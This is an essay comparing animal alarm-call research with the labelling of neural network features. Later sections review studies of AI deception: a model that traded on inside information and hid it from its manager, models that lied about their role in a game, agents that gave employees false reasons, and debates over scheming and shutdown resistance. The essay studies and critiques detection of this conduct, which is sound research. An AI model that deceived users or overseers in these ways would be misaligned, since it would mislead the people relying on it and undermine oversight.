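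We could treat the caller's identity as part of the signal, as Scarantino and Clay's definition allows. The alarm would then mean "hawk" from an old companion and little from a neighbour, and the neighbour's calls would no longer be false. But this would not explain why neighbours make that particular sound. Presumably they make it because it sometimes makes listeners leave. In an earlier experiment, breeders with juveniles beside them left immediately even when the caller was a stranger.

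Vervets also learn to discount a caller. In the 1988 habituation experiments, researchers played recordings of "wrrs" and "chutters", the vervets' two calls for encounters with other groups, when no other group was around. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) recall in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* that listeners that stopped reacting to one monkey's wrrs also discounted its chutters. They still responded to other monkeys' calls, and listeners that ignored one monkey's leopard alarms still responded to its eagle alarms.

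So the listeners had learned that one monkey was unreliable about one subject, not that wrrs in general mean "another group, or nothing". We would expect this if the call kept its meaning and that monkey's calls were false, though the vervets need no concept of falsehood to behave this way.

It is unclear whether the babblers are different. A new type of alarm restored their response, which shouldn't have happened if they had judged the drongo unreliable about predators. But one of the two types was an imitation of a starling, so the babblers may have thought that a starling was calling. An experiment in which they could see the drongo make both calls would help to settle this.

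Before calling a token false, a researcher also has to show that it is the same signal as the true ones. Tufted capuchin monkeys give predator alarms to distract others from food, and listeners often ignore these calls. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) set out to test whether listeners hear a slight difference in the sound or rely on the situation. If the capuchins could hear a difference, the "false alarm" might be a separate call with its own meaning.

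### "Leopard", "danger on the ground" or "climb"

Even if we agree that some calls are mistaken, we still have to say exactly what they are mistaken about. Pepperberg (2020) notes that Peter Marler himself had raised the possibility in 1974 that vervet alarms merely indicate "danger above" or "danger below". Or the leopard alarm might be closer to an instruction to climb. On most occasions the three labels agree, and only unusual ones separate them:

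| What is there when the monkey calls | "Leopard" | "Danger on the ground" | "Climb!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leopard on the ground | True | True | Good advice |
| A pack of wild dogs | False | True | Good advice |
| A leopard up in the tree | True | False | Bad advice |
| A warthog | False | False | Pointless advice |

The dispute over what a frog's brain activity represents when the frog snaps at prey is a simpler version of this problem. In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the cells involved as bug detectors, but noted that any small moving object would fool the frog. The cells might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake under the first two labels but not under the third, even if it eats nothing but pellets and starves.

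The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) thinks that "leopard" and "climb" needn't compete. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Millikan argues that some simple signals do the jobs of both lists. A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food, so it is an instruction to come and eat. It can do this only if there is food, so it is also a description of what is there. She thinks the predator alarms of chickens and vervets probably work in the same way.

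On this account, the chick acts directly on the call, without first forming a belief and then consulting its desires. Some evidence on how listeners respond does not fit this account well. Vervets choose different escapes from an eagle depending on where they are, and hens search less after a food call if they have just found corn. These listeners seem to use the descriptive half of the signal by itself.

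The philosopher Marc Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if we add the idea that some signals both describe and direct to the core of Millikan's theory, every representation must do both. If he is right, doing both cannot distinguish a simple kind of signal from other representations, as it was meant to.

### Choosing by function

Millikan's wider theory belongs to *teleosemantics*, which explains content by biological function. On her version, a signalling system evolves because receivers' responses to the signals bring a benefit, and each signal represents whatever had to be true for the response to bring that benefit. Climbing a tree helps against leopards but makes a monkey more vulnerable to eagles, so the leopard alarm is about leopards or similar predators. An infant that gives the eagle alarm for a leaf is making a mistake, because looking up for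 a leaf never helped any vervet survive.

This theory accounts well for the jays, because it ties a call's meaning to the circumstances in which the response helped, not to how often it helped. Millikan compares the blink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Similarly, a call can be about hawks even with fifty false alarms for every hawk, if the response persisted because of the rare real warnings.

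The main objection to the benefit theory is that benefits can depend on things an animal can't detect. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus and predators called snorfs that hunt them. One kimu is born with a liking for red, and climbs a hill each morning to enjoy the red sky. This happens to take it away from the snorfs, so its descendants flourish. The benefit theory implies that the state red light produces in a kimu means something like "no snorfs here", even though a kimu wouldn't recognise a snorf if it met one.

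The same problem affects the vervets. Climbing does a monkey no good if the leopard has just eaten, so strictly the alarm should mean "hungry leopard", though nothing suggests that vervets can tell hungry leopards from full ones. Withrington's solution adds a second condition, that the content must be among the things that normally cause the sender to signal. This excludes the leopard's hunger, which doesn't cause the call. A spotted shape does cause the call, but it is also excluded because fleeing from a mere shape brings no benefit.

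The combined theory still doesn't settle whether the call means "leopard" or "dangerous animal on the ground", since both cause the call and climbing helps against both. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing theory has solved this problem and proposes another version of teleosemantics that ties content to explanation.

For a network, training can again stand in for evolution, but the kimu problem remains, because the earlier layers may be unable to detect what made a feature useful in training.

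### Choosing by use

Another approach defines content by what a user can get out of a state. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, give a formal version. Let $h$ be the state that an input $x$ produces, $\pi$ the procedure that reads it, and $\bar{\pi}(x)$ the correct answer. Then

$h \text{ represents } s \iff \pi(h) = s, \qquad h \text{ misrepresents} \iff \pi(h) \neq \bar{\pi}(x)$

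provided that the system can get at least two different answers right. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. The report is the readout, so the activity in the person's visual cortex represents a snake, even though a rope caused it. Since the correct answer is "rope", it misrepresents.

The definition allows for error, but it doesn't determine the label. Suppose the readout is whether the frog snaps. Snapping at a pellet is an error if the possible answers are "food" and "no food", but the same snap is correct if they are "small dark moving thing" and "no such thing". Someone has to choose the set of answers before using the formula to determine whether the frog made an error.

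The danger is greater with a network, because the readout may be a probe that the researcher trained. One probe might be trained to detect "true" from a layer and another to detect "widely believed" from the same layer, and under this definition the layer would represent both. Using the network's own later layers as the readout gives the researcher less freedom to choose the label, but their responses may still fit several labels, as the frog's do.

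### Choosing by causal structure

A third approach looks at the job a state does in a larger computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out three conditions for a state to represent a property in some task:

- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to do the task.
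- Misrepresentation: the state could get the property wrong.

Their example is a puzzle from research on children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A simple procedure has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and a final step that compares the two.

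When the second pair shows two smiling faces, the second variable normally has the value "same", and the last step depends on it. If a researcher forces it to "different", the procedure gives the wrong answer. So the variable carries information about the pair, the procedure uses that information, and the variable can be wrong.

Suppose that a trained network follows this procedure except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We can say that the network computes sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it computes "same, or this one odd pair" without error. The label "eagle or leaf" raises the same problem. The second description fits the network exactly, so anyone who wants to call the result an error has to prefer a description that fits less well.

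Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons to prefer the simpler description and count the odd answer as an error. The simpler description may better predict what the network will do with new pictures, or the larger system may correct the odd answer. If the network goes on misjudging the odd pair in every setting, the exact description predicts its behaviour better, and only correction by the larger system could justify calling the answer an error. A researcher could look for correction in copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If a feature's activations on the supposed errors fade while its other activations remain, just as the infants' calls at leaves fade, that supports the narrower label.

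The strongest objection is that causal structure may be too easy to find. Finding a procedure inside a network means choosing a mapping from the network's activations to the procedure's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task can be mapped onto any procedure for that task if there is no limit on the mapping's complexity. If every procedure can be found this way, finding one is no evidence about which label is right.

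Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, but reply that a good explanation also has to work beyond the cases used to find it. If the network really compares pairs for sameness, it should handle arrows as well as faces once it can tell "up" from "down". Researchers often allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the activations, partly because a mapping that stays close to how the network works is more likely to hold for new inputs. However, nobody has shown that the right mapping must be simple.

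### What does a "truth" direction track?

The choice of label matters when someone uses a probe to argue that a model is honest. A direction that separates true statements from false ones could track truth, what people widely believe, or what somebody is likely to write. A language model is first trained to predict text, so the function-based theory initially favors the last of these.

Two early methods started the debate. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on activations from true and false statements. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues had published a method that needs no labels. It takes each statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two make this small:

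$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, and the second requires the probe to be confident. But any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair gives a perfect result. "Widely believed" would do so whenever people accept either a statement or its negation. With 100 pairs, about $10^{30}$ score assignments do equally well and only one of them matches the truth, though a linear probe can produce only some of these assignments.

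Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made this kind of criticism and tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Classifiers trained on ordinary statements did badly on statements containing "not". Probes trained by the label-free method could satisfy its requirements and still be poor at telling true from false. In the same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to half of their prompts and "shed" to the other half, and the label-free method often detected which word had been added.

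Later work explains the failure with negation. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues modelled the activations for a statement as a constant plus

$\tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A probe that sees only affirmative statements learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the truth then shifts its score by $\tau(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2)$. If the two directions are about equally long, this is close to zero, and the probe can only guess. Training on both kinds of statement recovers $t_G$ and removes "true if affirmative, false if negated" as a rival label.

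Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested "likely text" as a rival to the label "true" in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). "Oslo is not in Norway" is false, but a text predictor may well assign "Norway" a higher probability than "Peru" as the ending. In some of their sets of negated statements, the false ones were more probable than the true ones, and a probe could still pick out the true ones. This is good evidence against raw word probability as the label, but weaker evidence against a subtler rival such as "what a well-informed writer would say".

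Most probes have only two answers, so they must class a statement about an invented town as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad added a third class for statements that the model has no way to judge, and found that models carry a separate signal for it. If a probe passes this test, we can rule out the label "not obviously false". Jayabahu's 2026 game with allies and rivals rules out "the answer the model has been told to give", at least for the probe trained on both kinds of trial, although that probe may only be reading a stored digit.

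"Widely believed" is the hardest rival label to rule out, because most test statements are things people know. Popular misconceptions are the obvious test, but a model may have learned them as facts. If a probe classifies "you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" as true, the score alone can't show whether the direction tracks popularity or tracks truth in a model that has the fact wrong.

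A researcher could separate the labels by changing what comes before the claim. In one condition, the prompt gives strong evidence against it. In the other, the prompt introduces a list of popular myths and the claim appears in the list. The labels predict different scores:

| Context of the claim | "True" | "Widely believed" | "Likely to be written" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After strong evidence against it | Low | High | Low |
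| In a list of popular myths | Low | High | High |

Even the first pattern would support only the label "what the model takes to be true", since the model can be misinformed. That is the right label for an argument about honesty, because a person who sincerely repeats a myth is wrong but not lying.

### What does a "deception" feature track?

Roughly, to deceive someone, a speaker has to say something in order to make them believe what the speaker takes to be false, so a false statement alone is not enough. Language models are trained on many stories about deceit, and they can write a swindler's lines when a user asks for them. A feature could therefore be active because someone in the text is deceiving someone else, or because the model is misleading its user.

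The most informative comparisons are between text that only describes deceit, such as an honest summary of a spy novel, and text that deceives its reader without mentioning deceit, such as a false "yes, I ran the tests". If a feature is active on the summary and inactive on the false "yes", "stories about deception" would be a better label.

Something similar seems to happen with automatic labels. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues had models play a game in which lying about their role helped them win. SAE features with labels about deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering more than 100 such features did not stop the lying. The labels may still describe the text they came from.

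Trained probes have done better. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested one on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on factual statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive replies in their tests. In one test, the model traded shares on inside information and then hid this from its manager.

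The training data suggest a rival label for the probe, "playing a dishonest character". Success on other role-playing prompts can't rule that out. The insider-trading test is better, because nobody instructs the model to lie to the manager. But the replies in which it lies also concern wrongdoing, so the probe might track that instead. Testing the probe on replies in which the model openly confesses to the illegal trade would separate "wrongdoing" from "deception", since those replies involve the same offence without the lie.

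The stress tests in *Position* point to further rival labels. Sarcasm, games of giving wrong answers and translations of someone else's lie all set off deception probes, although in each case the speaker says something they don't believe without trying to mislead anyone. For the probes that failed these tests, "insincere or untrue words" is a better label than "deception".

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests for the opposite failure, in which a detector misses lies. It contains more than 70,000 lies and honest replies from four models, and the lies vary in what they are about and in the model's reason for lying. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal that the model lied. This suggests that they partly detect how lies usually look in text, which is a rival to the label "lying".

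*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, argues that to score a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The right label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. The drongo researchers could see that there was no predator, but researchers studying a model can't directly see whether a false answer is a lie, an honest mistake or part of a role the model thinks it has been asked to play. If their labels confuse these, a probe that matches the labels perfectly will confuse them too.

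So far, the tests justify using "deception" only as shorthand for a probe that picks out certain kinds of false or concealing replies. They don't show that any single direction means "the model is trying to mislead its user".

### Features with no human label

All the labels so far have been human words, and perhaps none of them fits. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*. They imagine a feature that is active for a broken promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. The label "violated expectation" comes close, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

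They support this with an argument from set theory. Any language has at most a countable infinity of finite descriptions. If a network has infinitely many possible states, the ways of dividing those states into two groups form a larger infinity, so most divisions have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and so have finitely many states. For them, the claim becomes that most divisions have no *short* description.

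This shows very little about the features that networks learn, because nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and no network would use them. A learned direction always has a finite description, its list of numbers, which takes 65,536 bits for 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. The important question is whether some much shorter description in human terms predicts what the feature does, and only experiments can answer it. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that the existence of xeno-representations is an empirical question.

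Their point about method is stronger. Researchers must choose a human category before they can train a probe, and they tend to judge SAE features by whether they can label them. Such methods will mostly find familiar concepts, whatever else is in the network. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate identifying a feature from interpreting it. A researcher can locate a feature, reproduce it and measure its effects before anyone knows what it means. Researchers who study animal calls do this routinely. For example, they can describe the rhythm and tempo of sperm whale calls in detail, though much of what the calls do remains unknown.

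They propose looking for features that recur reliably and have specific effects but have no good, stable label. The first two requirements matter because bad units also resist labelling, as did the artefacts that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2. A feature that mixes two unrelated topics would also have no good single label, even if people could understand both topics.

A missing label may also reflect the labeler's limits more than the feature itself. For those GPT-2 features, one language model's labels were no better than guessing, but another's were clearly better. Failing to describe a feature shows that it is hard to describe, and someone may find a better description later.

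Researchers also can't identify a feature's errors if it has no label. They may know exactly when it is active and what changes when they remove it, but until someone proposes what it is supposed to indicate, they can't tell a false alarm from a case they hadn't expected.

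## Whether to keep saying "refers" and "represents"

Researchers can describe when a signal occurs and what happens next even when nobody can say what it is about. In *Functionally referential signals*, Wheeler and Fischer (2012) wanted ethologists to limit themselves to this kind of description even when a call seemed easy to label. They proposed dropping the term "functionally referential" and writing "context-specific signals", "predator-specific alarm calls" or "food-specific calls" instead.

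They accepted that monkeys probably learn about predators from alarm calls, but they objected that the term had led people interested in the origins of language to study the wrong calls.

### The case for dropping the term

Their argument has four steps:

1. Monkeys have little control over which call they give.
2. Listeners are much more flexible, so any continuity with human language lies in how animals interpret calls.
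3. A call that occurs in only one context is easy to interpret, while an ambiguous call takes more working out.
4. So the calls that ethologists singled out as most like language probably demand the least of listeners, and the term directs research to the wrong place.

The claim about callers rests partly on anatomy. In humans, the motor cortex connects directly to the nerve cells that control the larynx, but monkeys seem to lack this connection. An older pathway triggers monkeys' inborn calls. Humans also have this pathway and use it for laughter and cries of pain. Wheeler and Fischer concluded that monkeys have some control over whether they call but can't choose which call to give. By 2020 Fischer had softened this a little, accepting that monkeys have some choice of call within limits.

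Saddleback tamarins, small South American monkeys, illustrate the claim about listeners. They seem to give one alarm call only to birds of prey, and when they hear it they usually look up at once. They give another to ground predators and in fights with neighbouring groups. When they hear that one, they tend to look towards the caller first and then down at the ground. Wheeler and Fischer think they look at the caller because they need more information to tell what the call means. But a ground predator is probably close to the caller, so they may just be looking for the predator.

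Wheeler and Fischer also admit that nobody knows whether combining a call with its context is hard for an animal, so the idea that the famous calls are easier for listeners to interpret is only a reasonable guess. The argument is also narrow, because a leopard alarm could still be about leopards even if it were easy to interpret and taught us little about language.

Their substitute terms can also be inaccurate. "Context-specific" still implies something about when animals call, even though it implies nothing about what the calls mean. Three years later, Price and colleagues found that only one of the female vervets' three alarms was clearly context-specific. "Food-specific" would be wrong for the hens that gave food calls before a dustbath.

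### Two ways to keep it

Scarantino and Clay kept the term by redefining it, so that a call can refer together with its context. Scarantino argues that human words often work this way. "I" and "today" pick out different people and days depending on who says them and when, and everyone agrees that they refer. Wheeler and Fischer want more research on how context changes what a call conveys, so the two sides would run many of the same experiments.

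Another defence of animal reference starts from the caller. In ordinary speech, people refer to a thing by using words to draw someone's attention to it, even if nobody listens. On this view, both the original and the revised criteria are the wrong test for reference because they ignore what the caller is trying to do.

The best evidence for reference in this sense comes from chimpanzees. Catherine Crockford and colleagues put a model viper on forest paths in Uganda. Chimpanzees called more when their companions hadn't seen the snake or heard an earlier alarm. They stopped once a companion had seen it, but not if the companion just moved away. This looks like an attempt to show somebody the snake. The chimpanzees could also be following a simpler rule, such as calling until the others behave as chimpanzees do around snakes. Researchers still disagree about how well chimpanzees understand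 what others know.

If reference requires a caller with intentions, vervets may not qualify. Network features almost certainly don't, since a network's earlier layers don't intend to communicate anything to later ones. "Represents" doesn't require intentions. Philosophers apply it to states that nobody sends on purpose, such as the activity in a frog's brain when the frog snaps at prey. For features, then, the open question is whether to say "represents".

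### What the term revealed and what it hid

Two essays for the fortieth anniversary of the vervet experiment review what functional reference achieved as an idea. In *Vervet Monkey Alarm Calls*, Snowdon (2020) credits it with providing a model for fieldwork that combines careful records of natural calls with playbacks. It also inspired a long search for similar calls in other species, which found surprisingly few. Chacma baboons' alarm calls vary with urgency. Ruffed lemurs have separate alarm calls for different predators but didn't respond to playbacks as expected.

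The names "leopard", "eagle" and "snake" are also too narrow for the vervet calls, since a longer paper from 1980 listed several other predators that prompted them. The names also leave out the vervets' other calls for alarming situations, since the team had picked the three that differed most.

Snowdon agrees with Wheeler and Fischer that flexibility is more interesting than a fixed link between a predator and a call. Cotton-top tamarins born in captivity gave no alarm calls to live snakes or birds of prey, but did give them to vets and cage-cleaning equipment. When researchers put white pepper in a favourite food, the first tamarins to taste it gave alarm calls. These monkeys had learned new things to be alarmed by. This is compatible with Wheeler and Fischer's account of callers, because it doesn't show that the monkeys choose their calls.

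In the few days after the drone flights over green monkeys, Fischer reports, the team played the sound of the drone by itself, and the monkeys scanned the sky. Fischer sees no basic difference between this and the way monkeys respond to calls. The hum meets both criteria for functional reference, since little else makes that sound and the monkeys respond suitably when no drone is there. A defender could reply that the criteria apply only to signals, but then we would be distinguishing calls from other noises mainly by the definition of a signal. Fischer doubts that functional reference explains more than older accounts of signalling did, but she thinks that without the vervet study, researchers wouldn't know half of what they now know about primate calls.

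### Three vocabularies for features

Interpretability researchers have a similar choice. They can use neutral wording to describe when a feature is active ("fires on earthquake reports"), causal wording to describe its effect on the output ("promotes words about earthquakes"), or content wording to name what it stands for ("represents earthquakes").

The three wordings can make the same neuron sound quite different. The Llama neuron for John the Ripper and the Gospel writer sounds muddled in neutral wording but simple in causal wording, because it just promotes "John".

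Some definitions of "feature" already settle whether a feature represents something. Barez and colleagues use the word for any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. They expect that strengthening or suppressing a feature will change behaviour related to the concept. On that definition, calling a direction a feature implies that it represents a concept and affects behaviour, and a direction with no human label isn't a feature, however reliable its effects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the confusion over the word to real disagreement about the right level for studying a network.

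The usual argument for neutral wording is that richer words mislead people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal to say "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning" for the steps a model writes out before its answer. The researchers who proposed it argue that "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate these systems and pursue questionable research. But the overview also notes that alternative terms have metaphors of their own. Even "fires on earthquake reports" isn't fully neutral, because "fires on news-agency prose" might describe the same activations equally well.

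### Ape language and AI scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns about studies of AI *scheming* by comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI system to have.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Without a count of her other combinations, nobody could tell whether she had invented a name or produced two apt signs by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had also hoped for a talking chimpanzee, documented every session with one called Nim. One famous string of 16 signs was a jumble of requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

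Fischer notes that the historian Gregory Radick called the vervet study "an ethological riposte" to these projects. The study had much of what the projects lacked, since the team played different calls under comparable conditions and counted the responses.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming repeats the ape researchers' faults: striking anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories and inflated language. In one study, models read transcripts and identified which came from tests with better-than-chance accuracy. The researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that identifying tests among other conversations is different from knowing whether one's own conversation is a test. They also suggest that researchers who study whether models resist shutdown could set up the same conflict on a harmless subject, such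 as which dessert to recommend. If a model is just as inconsistent about desserts, it may only be responding to contradictory instructions.

"Lessons from a Chimp" doesn't rule out scheming, and it accepts that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because the abilities of AI systems are growing fast. Research on features also differs from the ape studies because interpretability researchers can change a network's activations, whereas Terrace could only analyse what Nim did.

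In a published reply, a researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed about controls and theory but rejected the advice to avoid words for beliefs and desires. The researcher argued that avoiding them would make papers much harder to follow for no scientific gain. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose character may want things that the actor doesn't. The researcher replied that this comparison supports using the disputed words, because if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, they are the right words for the character, and users mostly deal with the character.

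This is a good defence of using such words for a model's behaviour, but not for its features. A character can want to deceive someone even if no single direction in the activations is that wish.

A name can also hide how much a result depends on the way it was measured. *Position* scored one set of model answers several times, changing the judge model and the cut-off, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. It also describes a model trained further on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, after which 5.88% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. The paper accepts human terms as long as the evidence matches the claim.

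One way to keep a loaded word is to define it by what an observer can check. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) define "deception" as systematically trying to cause a false belief, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. In their simulated office, AI agents divide up tasks on behalf of employees, two of whom privately refuse to work with the same colleague. An agent pressed for its reasons can't simultaneously be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task they want. Among the open-weight models, 135 agents pursued their employee's preference, and 107 of them gave a false reason or passed off some other true fact as the real reason, which Taraz and colleagues call deception.

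This is much like putting "functional" in front of "reference", and it has the same weakness. Even with the qualifier, many researchers kept treating functionally referential calls as closer to language than other calls. A purely behavioural definition also does little to help decide what a deception feature should track. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception from a model's internal states assumes a richer notion of deception, in which those states matter.

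### Labels as hypotheses

The main argument for content wording is that it gives researchers something to test. Calling the ground squirrels' whistle an "aerial alarm" implies that they won't whistle at mammals. They sometimes do, and exceptions like this led researchers to explain the calls by urgency. The plain name "whistle" couldn't have been wrong in this way, but it wouldn't have given researchers a prediction to check.

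Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability needs philosophers partly because philosophers are used to working out what such claims imply. Their example is introspection. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that models already know a lot about systems like themselves, so they could report accurately without introspecting. Later experiments therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. A researcher who claimed only that models "give accurate self-reports" would have had no reason to make that comparison.

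The example is better evidence that the distinction is useful than that philosophers are needed. Williams and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers can do philosophy themselves, but they think this takes training and that people without it will reinvent old ideas.

Too much caution can also lead to mistakes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, want AI researchers to adopt the methods of animal psychology, which has had to guard against crediting animals with too little as well as too much. In early tests, dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward when it moved inside a container. But the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects. Similarly, language models' trouble with large sums comes partly from the way software splits numbers into tokens, and feature absorption in an SAE can make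 a good label look wrong.

Treating labels as hypotheses works only if somebody tests them. Ethologists have a few dozen calls to test in a species, but an SAE can have a million automatically labeled features, and nobody will ever check most of those labels. It is more honest to describe the unchecked features in neutral terms than to say what they "represent".

Wheeler and Fischer's worry about where researchers focus also applies to neural network features. Features with neat labels are easy to find and write about, while others, like the "pointer-like" features in Gemma, are easier to overlook even when the model depends on them.

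### The Golden Gate Bridge in three vocabularies

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature in a sentence that mixes two of the vocabularies. The feature encoded the concept of the bridge, and emphasising it made the network fixate on the bridge. Separating the claims makes it easier to see what each would need:

| Wording | Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence against |
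|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The feature is active on text about the bridge and pictures of it | Precision and sensitivity on a stated mixture of material, including other bridges and other San Francisco sights | It is just as active on Alcatraz |
| Causal | Adding the feature makes the model write about the bridge | Steering on many unrelated prompts, at strengths that ordinary text produces, with an Alcatraz feature for comparison | The model writes about San Francisco in general, or the effect appears only at extreme strengths |
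| Content | The feature represents the bridge | Evidence of both kinds, plus cases in which rival labels predict different outputs | A rival label predicts the outputs better |

The model's fixation on the bridge supports the causal claim, but ordinary text about the bridge doesn't produce such a fixation. The demonstration therefore probably activated the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.

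A useful rival label for the content claim is "red suspension bridge". Suppose the feature is active on a photograph of Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which people often mistake for the Golden Gate. In neutral wording, the photograph is just another thing that activates the feature. In content wording, the activation is a mistake if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge and correct if it represents red suspension bridges.

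To test whether the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge or only a red suspension bridge, a researcher could add it to a prompt that mentions an unnamed red suspension bridge and asks which city it is in. The prompt should include this description because "San Francisco" is also the best guess for someone who knows only that the bridge is red. If the feature carries only the information already in the prompt, adding it should make little difference to the answer. If it represents the Golden Gate, the model should become much more confident that the bridge is in San Francisco and that it opened in 1937.
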